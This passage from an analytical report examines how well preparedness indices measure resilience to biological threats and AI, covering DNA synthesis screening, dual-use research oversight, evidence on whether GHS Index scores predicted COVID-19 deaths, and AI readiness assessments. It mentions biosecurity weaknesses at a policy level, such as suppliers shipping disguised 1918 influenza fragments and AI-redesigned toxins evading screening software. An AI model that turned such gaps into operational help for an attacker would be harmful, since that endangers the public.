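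**DNA synthesis.** Companies make DNA to order from a sequence that a customer sends them. Screening means comparing the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checking who the customer is. At least seven African countries have active markets in synthetic DNA, but the GHS Index researchers found no African country that requires screening. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. In a framework from the same year, the American government told recipients of federal research money to buy from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, in a draft biotechnology law.

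Nobody publishes a reliable figure for the share of DNA synthesis orders screened worldwide. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen orders, has estimated that they hold about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity. The estimate covers capacity rather than orders and leaves out laboratories that make DNA on their own machines.

Even an accurate share could mislead, because a malicious buyer would look for a supplier that doesn't screen. The number of suppliers that would ship a dangerous order is therefore more informative. In a test made public in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. No law forbade the shipments, so a regulator checking only for compliance would have found no violations.

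Tests also need repeating because the technology changes. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and other researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often missed the DNA that encodes them. After updates, the software caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. The GHS score of a country with a screening law would have stayed the same throughout.

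**Dangerous research.** Dual-use research is work done for legitimate reasons that someone could also use to cause harm, such as a study of what makes a virus spread more easily. The 2021 GHS Index found that 94 per cent of countries had no national oversight of it. In Africa, the average score for dual-use research and DNA screening together was 1.85 out of 100 in 2026. Only six countries, including Rwanda and Uganda, scored above zero, each for making an agency responsible for oversight. None of the six requires this oversight by law, so it is unclear what their agencies could do if a laboratory refused to cooperate. WHO's external evaluation has one supporting question on the subject, and none of its scoring levels for biosafety specifically requires a country to review such research.

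The US order of May 2025 also paused federal funding for some dangerous experiments until officials wrote a new policy. The earlier American system shows why counting reviews isn't enough. By early 2023, a federal panel set up in 2017 to examine research on potential pandemic viruses had reviewed only three projects. The low number could mean that very few scientists proposed such work, or that funding agencies failed to refer it. An auditor could find out by checking a random sample of funded projects to see how many the agencies should have sent to the panel.

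**Laboratory safety.** African countries have improved their rules from a very low base. The number with an agency to enforce biosafety law rose from one in 2021 to 12 in 2026, and the number with some biosafety training rose from 14 to 26, although much of the training is not standardized or compulsory. Only eight countries keep a record of which facilities hold dangerous pathogens.

Laboratories have expanded faster than the rules. The share of African countries with a nationwide system for transporting specimens rose from 19 to 56 per cent over the same period. These systems help doctors identify outbreaks, but they also increase the number of dangerous samples in transit and storage, so a country could gain points for detection while its risk of an accident grew. Accident counts would help show whether this was happening, but few countries publish them, and a low count may only mean that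 laboratories do not report accidents.

**Unknown pathogens.** A laboratory can detect measles and cholera reliably and still miss a new virus. In the self-assessment that countries submit to WHO, the ability to identify unknown pathogens appears only at level 5 of the item on laboratory testing, alongside several other requirements. A country at level 4 may therefore lack this ability, or may have it but miss another requirement.

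Surveillance is widespread in Africa but often slow. In the 2026 index, 53 of the 54 countries had continuing surveillance for unusual disease events, but only four analysed the data every day. Wastewater testing, which can reveal an outbreak before patients reach a doctor, took place in some form in 52 countries, but only 16 had a continuing national programme. Many of the others tested mainly for polio, and those tests will not detect a new virus.

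Metagenomic sequencing can in principle detect pathogens that are not on a predefined list, because it reads all the genetic material in a sample. A few research groups run it on wastewater. The best indicator of its performance would be the share of the population infected by the time the system raises an alarm. If infections double every three days, a system that detects a virus when 0.01 per cent of people have caught it gives about 20 days more warning than one that detects it at 1 per cent. Assessors could estimate this share by adding known quantities of harmless genetic material to sewage and recording how much it takes to trigger an alarm.

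The time needed to produce a vaccine or drug is easy to define but hard to measure before an emergency. For COVID-19, 326 days passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and Britain's authorisation of the first fully tested vaccine. The 100 Days Mission, an international initiative, aims to cut this to 100. The American company Moderna had designed a vaccine and had its first batch ready for trials after about six weeks. Most of the remaining time went on testing and building up production.

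Measures of how quickly vaccines become available should include the time it takes to distribute them after authorisation. At the end of 2021, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccines, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. African governments have since become better at approving products than at preparing to distribute them. The GHS Index found that 85 per cent of African countries have an agency that approves new vaccines and drugs, but only 22 per cent have a public plan for managing a surge in medical supplies.

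Access also depends on negotiations over an annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which will set out how countries share pathogen samples and the benefits that come from them, such as vaccines. Members were still negotiating the annex in May 2026, and WHO (2026) reported that they would consider the outcome in May 2027 or at a special session in 2026. The agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt the annex.

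### Attackers who adapt

Laboratory safety and biosecurity make up about 1 per cent of WHO's self-report and two of the 56 indicators in its external evaluation. In the 2021 GHS Index, biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use research together make up about 8 per cent of the total, so a country could in theory score above 90 on the index with nothing in place to prevent the misuse of biology.

A deliberate outbreak can start much larger than a natural one, although hospitals, laboratories and vaccines work in largely the same way against both once the outbreak is under way. If a natural outbreak begins with one person and infections double every three days, it takes about 30 days to reach 1,000 people. An attacker who infected 1,000 people at the outset would remove the 30 days in which a good surveillance system might have contained the disease. The attacker could also release the pathogen in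 several cities at once, and a country that relies on moving staff from quiet regions would have nowhere to take them from.

Attribution, or establishing who was responsible for an attack, can deter attackers and help police stop the next attack, but it can be very slow. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, investigators spent years pursuing the wrong scientist. They closed the case in 2010 after concluding that another scientist, who had since died, was responsible. A scientific review in 2011 found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. Existing scores reward countries for linking their health and security authorities, but do not measure whether those authorities could identify an attacker.

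Blind tests could measure part of this ability. In a 2020 competition, teams used machine learning to work out which laboratory had designed a piece of DNA, and the best entries included the right laboratory among their ten guesses about 95 per cent of the time. Those laboratories had published their designs and were not trying to hide. A harder test would include designers missing from the database and others who deliberately copied someone else's style.

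The scores also give little indication of how a country would handle a second attack. Suppose a government has 10 million doses of a drug, uses 8 million after the first attack and needs six months to replace them. If the attacker strikes again after one month, most of the stockpile will still be gone. The GHS questions cover whether a stockpile exists and whether officials review it each year. Economist Impact concedes that there is no international standard for a sufficient stockpile and that governments reveal little about what theirs contain. Assessors could ask how long it would take to refill a stockpile, which a government might disclose more readily than its contents. They could also run exercises in which a second outbreak begins before the first has ended.

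An attack on the food supply might not make anyone ill. Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, which was not deliberate, led to the slaughter of more than 6 million animals and cost about £8 billion, but killed no people. The GHS Index covers veterinary services and diseases that pass from animals to people, but its 2021 edition awards a point on foot-and-mouth to countries that publish livestock vaccination figures, regardless of how many animals they have vaccinated. None of its 96 subindicators is about crop disease, although a fungus that destroyed wheat across several exporting countries could cause hunger far away. A better set of indicators would include how quickly inspectors identify a new crop disease, how many varieties farmers plant and how many months of grain the country holds.

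Damage to ecosystems is even further from what these systems measure. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. No such bacteria exist, and the scientists thought making them would take at least a decade. If the bacteria escaped, they might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and have few natural predators to limit their spread. Hospital beds and vaccine factories would do little against an organism that had established itself in soil and oceans. The most important indicators would be whether research funders refuse to pay for work to create mirror bacteria and whether governments have made it illegal.

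## Did preparedness scores predict what happened in the COVID-19 pandemic?

The GHS Index first appeared in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 spread around the world. It ranked the United States first, with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom second, with 77.9, according to *Health system resilience and pandemic response* (2025). Singapore ranked 24th and China 51st. The two top-ranked countries then suffered heavy losses, while Singapore largely prevented infections and deaths in the first two years.

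The COVID-19 pandemic is the largest test so far of indicators of institutional resilience. Almost every country had a preparedness score beforehand and then faced the same virus. But the virus reached countries at different times, their populations differed in age, and some governments counted deaths much better than others. Whether the scores seem to have predicted outcomes depends largely on how researchers account for these differences.

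### Why well-prepared countries seemed to do worse

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) published one of the first tests in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, comparing countries' scores with their reported COVID-19 deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. The correlation was 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, so countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths. Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman (2021) wrote in *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* that the countries predicted to perform best were among the worst hit. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) reviewed the literature in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* and found that most published tests had been unfavorable to the GHS Index.

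Age explains part of this. Countries with high scores tend to be rich, rich countries have older populations, and COVID-19 killed old people far more often than young ones. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, estimated that age, which no health ministry could have changed, accounted for 47 per cent of the variation between countries in the share of infected people who died.

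High-scoring countries also recorded COVID-19 deaths more completely. Suppose COVID-19 kills 1,000 people per million in one country, which records 900 of the deaths, and 2,000 per million in another, which records 200. The first country has half the death rate of the second but reports a rate more than four times as high. Ledesma and colleagues cite a study in Zambia that found an undercount as large as the second country's, with ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) found no relationship between GHS scores and reported cases 100 days into a country's outbreak. When it used estimated infections instead, a score 10 per cent higher was associated with 13.5 per cent fewer infections.

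The relationship between scores and deaths also depended on when deaths were counted. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) tracked the correlation between scores and death rates in the major EU countries and the United Kingdom. It was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021, when higher scores went with lower death rates. Wealthy countries with busy airports probably received the virus first, when hospitals had no proven treatment, and later waves hit countries that had escaped the first.

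### Adjusting for age and uncounted deaths

Ledesma and colleagues tried to remove the effects of age and poor counting in a study of 183 countries. To deal with poor counting, they used estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which are all deaths above the number expected in normal times. To deal with age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at American rates for their age:

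Mortality ratio = excess deaths / (*u*₁ × *p*₁ + *u*₂ × *p*₂ + …)

Here *u*₁ is the American death rate in the first age group, *p*₁ is the number of people of that age in the country, and so on for the other groups. A ratio of 2 means the country had twice as many deaths as it would have had at American rates.

Suppose the American death rate is 1 per 1,000 people under 65 and 15 per 1,000 older people. At those rates, a country where 20 per cent of people are over 65 would be expected to have 3,800 deaths per million, and one where 3 per cent are over 65 would be expected to have 1,420. If both had 2,840, the ratio of actual to expected deaths would be 0.75 in the older country and 2.0 in the younger one, so the younger country would have done much worse despite having the same overall death rate.

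Before the adjustment for age, the correlation between GHS scores and excess deaths was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. After the adjustment, it was −0.39, a moderate correlation that accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in the mortality ratio. When Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for national income, a score five points higher was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

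The American standard may exaggerate the change. Some evidence suggests that COVID-19 deaths in poorer countries were less concentrated among the old. If so, American rates predict too few deaths in a young, poor country and make its ratio look too high. Ledesma and colleagues tried 21 other countries as the standard and got nearly identical ratios, but all were in Europe, North America or north-east Asia.

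The index's individual items differed a great deal. Negative numbers in this table mean that better scores went with lower mortality:

| Item | Correlation with mortality ratio | Change in ratio per 5 points, allowing for income (95 per cent range) |
|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 | −0.21 (−0.32 to −0.10) |
| Capacity of hospitals and clinics | −0.41 | −0.10 (−0.20 to just below 0) |
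| Access to communications infrastructure | −0.40 | −0.17 (−0.30 to −0.04) |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |
| Biosecurity | −0.28 | −0.05 (−0.13 to 0.04) |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 | −0.11 (−0.29 to 0.06) |
| Epidemiology workforce | −0.11 | −0.07 (−0.15 to 0.01) |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 | −0.06 (−0.16 to 0.04) |

Government effectiveness, a general score based on perceptions, predicted deaths much better than anything specific to emergencies. It belongs to the risk environment category, which had the strongest correlation of the six categories (−0.59). The United States had the highest GHS score, but among the 57 high-income countries in the study, it had only the 30th-best risk environment and the 41st-lowest mortality ratio.

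Exercises and emergency operations may still be useful despite their weak results. After adjusting for income, the estimated effect of exercises is as large as that of the whole prevention category, but so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. Both items are also mostly structural indicators, so a government can score well on them and still respond badly.

The biosecurity result casts doubt on all the others. Rules that keep people from stealing dangerous germs from laboratories are very unlikely to have saved many lives from a virus that arrived from abroad. Yet biosecurity had a stronger correlation with low mortality than the epidemiology workforce did. Epidemiologists call this kind of check a negative control. If something that should have no effect seems to have one, there is probably another cause. The most likely one here is wealth, since the biosecurity result is compatible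 with no effect after adjusting for income. Ledesma and colleagues suggest that prevention helped by sparing hospitals other outbreaks, which is plausible for childhood vaccination but much less so for laboratory security.

### Whose count of the dead?

Ledesma and colleagues used excess death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington. When they used estimates from WHO or *The Economist* instead, the association between the overall score and mortality disappeared. Only the risk environment category was still associated with fewer deaths.

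In countries that scored below 40, the IHME estimates were generally two to three times as high as WHO's. Higher death estimates for low-scoring countries make a high score look more protective, so the result depends largely on which estimate is used. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two estimates rely too heavily on reported deaths, which would bring back the old bias. They may be right, but nobody can check this for many countries. *An Ecological Study on the Mortality Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026) reports that estimates based on death registers exist for only 97 of the 174 countries it covers. For the rest, including India and China, models fill in the missing figures.

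Such models predict a country's deaths from other facts about it. If those facts resemble what the index measures, such as the quality of health care, the model itself creates part of the correlation.

Three of the study's eight authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which runs the index, and others worked at Brown University, whose School of Public Health helps construct the index. The paper declares no competing interests. It includes the check that undermined its main finding, which is a good reason to trust its calculations. Its conclusion that preparedness is "effective in reducing mortality" is harder to accept, because it relies on one of three sets of estimates and on a correlation that may have other causes.

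### Separating preparedness from wealth

Other researchers have used different countries, outcomes and editions of the index. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared countries at similar levels of economic development. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at islands separately. Bollyky and colleagues included trust and corruption among the possible explanations. Their results differ:

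| Study | Countries or territories | Outcome | Edition of the index | Result for the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | Excess deaths adjusted for age, 2020–2021 | 2021, checked against 2019 | Fewer deaths, with one of three estimates |
| Jang and colleagues | 59 | Excess deaths as a share of normal deaths, 2020–2024 | 2021 | Fewer deaths in 2020 and 2021, but mostly no clear link within economic groups |
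| Boyd and colleagues | 189 | Excess deaths adjusted for age, 2020–2021 | 2019 | Fewer deaths outside islands, no link among islands |
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177 | Infections, and deaths per infection, to September 2021 | 2019 | No link |

Jang and colleagues studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, so their results do not depend on modelled deaths. Across all the countries, higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When they split the countries into advanced and emerging economies, using the International Monetary Fund's classification, the association weakened within each group and was no longer statistically significant in most years.

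Suppose, for example, that two rich countries score 55 and 65 and both have 10 per cent more deaths than normal, while two poorer countries score 40 and 50 and both have 25 per cent more. Across all four, higher scores go with fewer deaths. But within each pair the country with the higher score does no better, and knowing only which countries are rich would predict the deaths just as well.

The real groups differed in a similar way, with advanced economies averaging 57.9 points and emerging ones 47.4. The gap was widest in the risk environment category (76.0 against 59.6), so the category that best predicts deaths is also the one most closely tied to economic development. Jang and colleagues conclude that preparedness scores may be more useful as signs of a country's general capacity than as predictors of deaths among similar countries.

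Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because splitting 59 countries leaves small groups. In a group of 30, a true correlation of −0.39 would fail to reach statistical significance about four times in ten. The sample also leaves out most poor countries, whose death records are incomplete and where a first working laboratory might make the most difference. Expressing excess deaths as a share of normal deaths adjusts only roughly for age. When Jang and colleagues entered all six categories into one model for 2021, higher scores for both early detection and risk environment were associated with lower mortality. A health ministry can improve early detection directly, although the categories overlap too much to be sure of their separate effects.

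Adjusting for wealth can also hide part of the effect being measured. If rich countries merely happen to have more laboratories, comparing equally rich countries helps show what the laboratories achieve. But if effective government helps make a country rich, the same comparison hides part of its effect. In Ledesma and colleagues' analysis, adjusting for income reduced the estimated effect of the prevention category from −0.19 to −0.11 but left that of government effectiveness unchanged at −0.21. National income therefore does not explain the result for government effectiveness, although some other advantage of well-governed countries still might.

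The edition of the index matters because a prediction has to come before the event. The 2021 edition appeared when the pandemic was almost two years old, so some of its scores may reflect how countries had already coped. A government that had handled the virus well might have gained public confidence, and one that had activated its emergency plan earned a point for doing so. Jang and colleagues used only the 2021 edition. Ledesma and colleagues repeated their analysis with the 2019 scores and got nearly identical results, so their finding probably did not result from using the later edition.

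### The advantage of being an island

Dieleman and others argued in 2024 that tests of preparedness scores must account properly for national income. Boyd and colleagues tried to answer this criticism with an analysis that adjusted for income and corruption, used only the 2019 scores, and compared 47 islands with 142 other countries and territories.

Outside the islands, countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, the model predicts 26.7 fewer if its score were ten points higher. Because the model uses the cube root of deaths, the predicted reduction grows with the death rate, reaching about 57 for a country with 300 excess deaths per 100,000. On islands, deaths did not vary with the score. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere.

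Many islands have poor preparedness scores but could close their borders more easily, so including them in earlier studies weakened any link between scores and deaths. That advantage helps only if an island uses it, and the United Kingdom, which Boyd and colleagues count as an island, was slow to restrict travel. *Comparing the Covid-19 response and major outcomes in island nations* (Summers, Kerr and colleagues, 2025) found that wealthy island nations that tried to keep the virus out, such as Australia and New Zealand, generally did better than those that tried only to slow it down.

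The GHS Index gave countries credit for not having restricted trade and travel because of disease. This made sense as a way to discourage governments from punishing neighbours that report outbreaks honestly. In this pandemic, however, the index withheld points from governments willing to use one of the most effective defences. In Ledesma and colleagues' study, the item had almost no correlation with mortality (0.04).

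An earlier version of the island analysis, which used 2021 scores for 49 islands and 145 other jurisdictions, reached the same conclusion about deaths. It also linked high scores to faster economic growth during the pandemic, but the published version found no robust evidence of this link. Boyd and colleagues, like Ledesma's team, used death estimates from an IHME project, so their study is not an independent check on those estimates.

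### Trust

Bollyky and colleagues analyzed infections and deaths per infection separately, because the measures that slow a virus differ from those that keep patients alive. After adjusting both outcomes for conditions such as age, season, altitude and income, they tested whether 28 factors that a government could influence explained the remaining differences.

Scores on the GHS Index and the Joint External Evaluation did not predict countries' infection rates or the share of infected people who died, and neither did government effectiveness. Countries where people had more trust in their government and in one another had fewer infections, but infected people there were no less likely to die. Lower corruption was also associated with fewer infections. If trust was the cause, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented 13 per cent of the world's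 infections, and raising it to Denmark's level of trust in other people would have prevented 40 per cent. Trust may have reduced infections partly by increasing vaccination, since more trusting societies had higher coverage where vaccines were available.

Government effectiveness was the best predictor among the individual items in Ledesma and colleagues' study but predicted nothing in Bollyky and colleagues' study, although both teams used IHME data. The order of the calculations may explain part of the difference. Suppose each step up a score's scale really lowers infections by 10 per cent, and half of the score's variation can be predicted from income and the other background conditions. Bollyky and colleagues' method would estimate a reduction of only about 5 per cent, because its first stage has already attributed the rest to those conditions. The method most underestimates the effects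 of scores that are closely tied to wealth, such as government effectiveness and the GHS Index. Ledesma and colleagues avoided this problem by adjusting for income and estimating the score's effect in the same step, but their model included fewer background conditions.

The results on trust have weaknesses too. Surveys do not cover every country, so Bollyky and colleagues statistically estimated the missing data on trust in government. People also tend to trust one another less in unequal and corrupt countries. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argues that inequality, not preparedness, predicts how badly a pandemic goes. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, countries with less inequality did have lower mortality, but the correlation was only −0.17. Because so many national characteristics vary together, comparisons between countries cannot show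 whether changing any one of them would have saved lives.

Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems because national laws and much of the health system are the same. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (2024) found lower COVID-19 mortality where social trust was higher. Its surveys date from 2002 to 2018, so the pandemic cannot have influenced the answers. Preparedness scores predicted mortality less well. Boyce (2023), in *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, tested two indices across the 50 states and the District of Columbia. States that scored as better prepared reported more deaths in the first part of 2020. In the next period, one index was associated with lower excess mortality. No other association was significant.

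### Does a useful indicator have to predict deaths?

In *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) argue that it does not. They point out that a single death total is a crude summary of a response that lasted years, and that no preparedness score measures whether political leaders will use the capacities they have. They think the purpose of scores is to find gaps in capacities that are "necessary, but not sufficient" for a good response. They add that countries can hold one another accountable for building a laboratory but not for having good leaders or a trusting public.

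The purpose of an indicator matters. A fire inspector who finds a building without extinguishers has found a real gap, even if extinguishers explain little of the difference in fire deaths between cities. But calling a capacity necessary also implies that countries without it should do badly. Bollyky and colleagues argue that COVID-19 disproved this for overall preparedness scores, citing Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic, which had low scores but, after adjustment, few infections and few deaths per infection.

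Those three examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because the Philippines is an archipelago, the Dominican Republic shares an island with Haiti, and Burundi's figures depend heavily on modelling. The island results support the same point more convincingly. A country with a low score could have few COVID-19 deaths if it kept the virus out, so a high overall score was not necessary. Some of the capacities the score measures may still have been necessary once the virus was spreading.

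The best way to test Stoto and colleagues' argument is to compare each indicator with an outcome closer to what it measures. A laboratory score should predict how many days a country took to confirm its first cases, and a medical supplies score should predict how many hospitals ran out of masks. Leadership and trust have less influence on these outcomes than on total deaths. If a score failed to predict them, it would be hard to argue that a low score reveals a gap worth filling.

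Boyd and colleagues cite a study of 191 countries that linked higher GHS scores to smaller declines in childhood vaccination between 2020 and 2022. The study compared changes within the same countries over time, which removes the effect of fixed characteristics, such as being an island. Keeping routine services running in a crisis is also a direct sign of coping capacity.

Stoto and colleagues also interpret the strong result for the risk environment category as a sign that the GHS Index measures resilience well, because the index covers social conditions as well as technical preparedness. They write that Ledesma and colleagues controlled for the index's other categories, but Ledesma and colleagues tested each category in a separate model, so the result may include the effects of the other five. Even if it doesn't, the result would support using that one category, but not trusting the overall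 score. A health minister can reasonably use the index as a checklist, but the evidence does not justify promising that ten more points would save a given number of lives.

### From one virus to engineered pathogens and AI

A study of 183 countries in the COVID-19 pandemic covers only one virus. Including more countries makes the estimates for that virus more precise, but it cannot show whether the same indicators would predict deaths from another. Researchers have little other evidence to use. Most of the studies on biological risks found by *No Place to Hide?* (2026), a review of regional resilience to global catastrophes, concern COVID-19.

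COVID-19 killed about 3.4 of every 1,000 people it infected, most of them old. An engineered virus might kill one in ten at any age, and the indicators could then predict outcomes differently. Trust could matter less if people needed less persuasion to stay at home, but more if nurses and lorry drivers refused to work. Hospitals that coped with COVID-19 could fill within days. An island would lose much of its advantage if an attacker released the virus there.

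COVID-19 was not a fair test of the biosecurity items, which are meant to prevent a release. Their correlation with COVID-19 deaths is therefore not evidence for or against their ability to prevent an attack. An earlier study by Boyd and other researchers, using pre-pandemic data, found that a ten-point higher score on the GHS Index was associated with a 4.8 per cent lower share of deaths from communicable diseases. That result covers many pathogens, but all were familiar, and poor countries suffer more from infectious disease for many reasons besides weak preparedness.

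How far the findings apply to AI depends on why an indicator worked. If trust reduced infections, it probably did so because people accepted vaccines and kept their distance. During an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, engineers and officials would carry out most of the response, and public trust would matter mainly if the government had to ration electricity or ask people to ignore false messages. Effective government should help in more kinds of crisis, because any emergency requires officials to make decisions, spend money and get their orders carried out. Assessments of resilience to AI can therefore reasonably include it, but the correlation of −0.60 comes from COVID-19 and doesn't show how much effective government would help in an AI crisis.

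The methods for testing preparedness scores against COVID-19 outcomes apply to AI resilience better than the numerical results do. Assessors of AI resilience could publish their scores before an incident, state which outcomes the scores should predict, and later compare countries of similar wealth that faced similar attacks. They would need an agreed way to count the harm, which researchers still lack for COVID-19 after years of work. They could also include a negative control, such as deaths from floods. If a score for AI safety laws predicted those deaths as well as it predicted losses from AI incidents, it would probably be measuring wealth or general competence.

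## What do current assessments of AI resilience measure?

Several organisations now publish assessments of how well countries or companies have prepared for AI. Nobody appears to have checked these assessments against actual losses, as researchers did with preparedness scores after COVID-19, so readers have to judge them by their contents. They also treat attacks differently, so the same AI-assisted break-in could make a country look weaker in one assessment and better prepared in another.

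### How much resilience is enough?

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, which Milan Gandhi and three colleagues proposed in 2025, covers more parts of resilience than the other assessments. It sorts indicators into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity, and its prototype applies them to cyberattacks and to attacks with chemical or biological weapons. For cyberattacks, the vulnerability indicators include a country's reliance on digital services. Coping capacity includes the number of security professionals and how widely organisations install software patches. Adaptive capacity includes the training of future specialists and security standards for critical infrastructure.

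Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control over AI, but they found the definitions too undeveloped to measure a country against.

They tried the framework on Australia, using public data. Where they could, they compared it with the average for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The entries included these:

| Category | Chemical and biological attacks | Cyberattacks |
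|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people (OECD average 4.6) | 30.5 per cent of businesses with ten or more employees had experienced attacks (OECD average 19.5) |
| Coping capacity | Two of six surveyed hospitals in Queensland had held relevant training in the past year | A national response centre that operates day and night |
| Adaptive capacity | No requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA | 15 per cent of government bodies met required security practices in 2024 |

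The quality of this evidence varies. Much of the biological half comes from the 2021 GHS Index, so it has the same weaknesses as that index. For cyberattacks, the number of software developers on GitHub stands in for the number of security professionals, although most developers have never defended against an attack. One entry, on the national health response plan, is a grade of B− from "Claude", apparently Anthropic's AI model.

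Some entries also conflict. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, places Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index, which mainly records whether a country has the right laws, agencies and programmes. However, few Australian government bodies were following the required practices. This second finding is closer to a performance indicator and is more consistent with the Medicare breach of June 2026. Gandhi and colleagues had also found no record of the Australian government using databases of AI incidents, and suggested that it might lack a systematic view of AI failures. A year later, the government learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI. The apparent gap in incident monitoring was more informative here than the high cybersecurity ranking, although one case cannot validate the framework.

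The trial by Gandhi and colleagues could not establish whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had not defined an adequate level of resilience or collected matching data from other countries, and many of their sources were themselves rankings. They gave no overall score, and their firmest conclusions were that Australia could improve its medical stockpiles, DNA screening, specialist training and government cybersecurity.

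Assessors can set a baseline only after they choose a common scenario, and comparisons with other countries cannot replace that baseline. If 1 per cent of the population needed a hospital bed at the peak of an engineered pandemic, those patients alone would require 10 beds per 1,000 people. Australia has 2.5, and even the OECD average of 4.6 would be less than half of what it needed. In an outbreak a tenth as severe, outbreak patients would need one bed per 1,000, and Australia might manage without building any more.

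The missing baseline matters more because Gandhi and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use the results to decide on safeguards. They write that a model with some offensive abilities might deserve less priority as a risk in a country that is "meaningfully resilient to cyber risks". Critics of resilience worry about this use. Without a baseline, nobody can say when a country is resilient enough to justify giving the model less priority. An attacker in a well-defended country could also use the model against a poorly defended one.

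### Attacks that count as weakness

The framework lists the number and severity of cyberattacks and the presence of extremist and terrorist groups under vulnerability, but both describe hazard. If the police broke up such a group, the country would appear less vulnerable, although its hospitals and laboratories would be no better prepared.

Australia's 30.5 per cent has at least three possible explanations. Australian businesses may be targeted more often, have weaker defences, or be better at noticing attacks. Only weak defences are a vulnerability. To measure them, an assessor could run the same simulated attack on a sample of businesses in each country and count how many it penetrated.

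The GHS Index adds more information about hazard to the Australian trial, which uses the index's score for political and security risk. That score covers terrorism and armed conflict as well as government effectiveness.

Gandhi and colleagues were mainly concerned about overlap between vulnerability and coping capacity. They considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, but rejected this as too hard to put into practice. That definition would have separated vulnerability from coping capacity more clearly. It would also have helped separate vulnerability from hazard, provided that assessors estimated the harm from the same specified attack in every country.

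### What 24 governments have in place

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 by the World Internet Conference, includes a readiness assessment of 24 countries. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. The report's writing group came from the organisation's staff, two Chinese universities and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Zeng Yi, who heads that institute, led the programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors included foreign researchers and Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent.

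The report says its results should not be read as a ranking of countries, and it calculates no overall scores. Bias is still possible because the writing group chose the indicators and judged the evidence, and China is one of the countries assessed. But the group published its rules in full, so other researchers can repeat the work and challenge individual judgments.

The assessors answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from public sources. Laws and institutions had to exist by 31 August 2026, and actions such as investigations and exercises had to have taken place since January 2024. The answers determine a tier for each of 22 indicators, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. The World Internet Conference treats S and A as signs of "relatively stable arrangements". It groups the indicators into six dimensions:

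| Dimension | Ratings in tier S or A | Most common strength | Most common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 countries) | Resources and implementation (7) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Continuous monitoring of risks (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Sharing warnings and joint exercises (7) |
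| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) | Reporting of incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about a third) | Rules for data, supply chains and open models (5) |

(The last two columns give the number of countries in tier S or A, out of 24.)

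The percentages are shares of ratings, not of countries. Verification and compliance, for example, has three indicators and so 72 ratings, of which 26 (36 per cent) were in the top two tiers. A country could contribute to that 36 per cent by publishing transparency reports even if it had no system for reporting incidents.

Governments have evidently made more progress on standards and monitoring than on the powers they would need to restrict a dangerous system. About two thirds of the countries assessed have stable arrangements for monitoring risks, but only about 40 per cent have stable arrangements for responding to incidents. High-income countries did better overall, as they do on biological preparedness scores.

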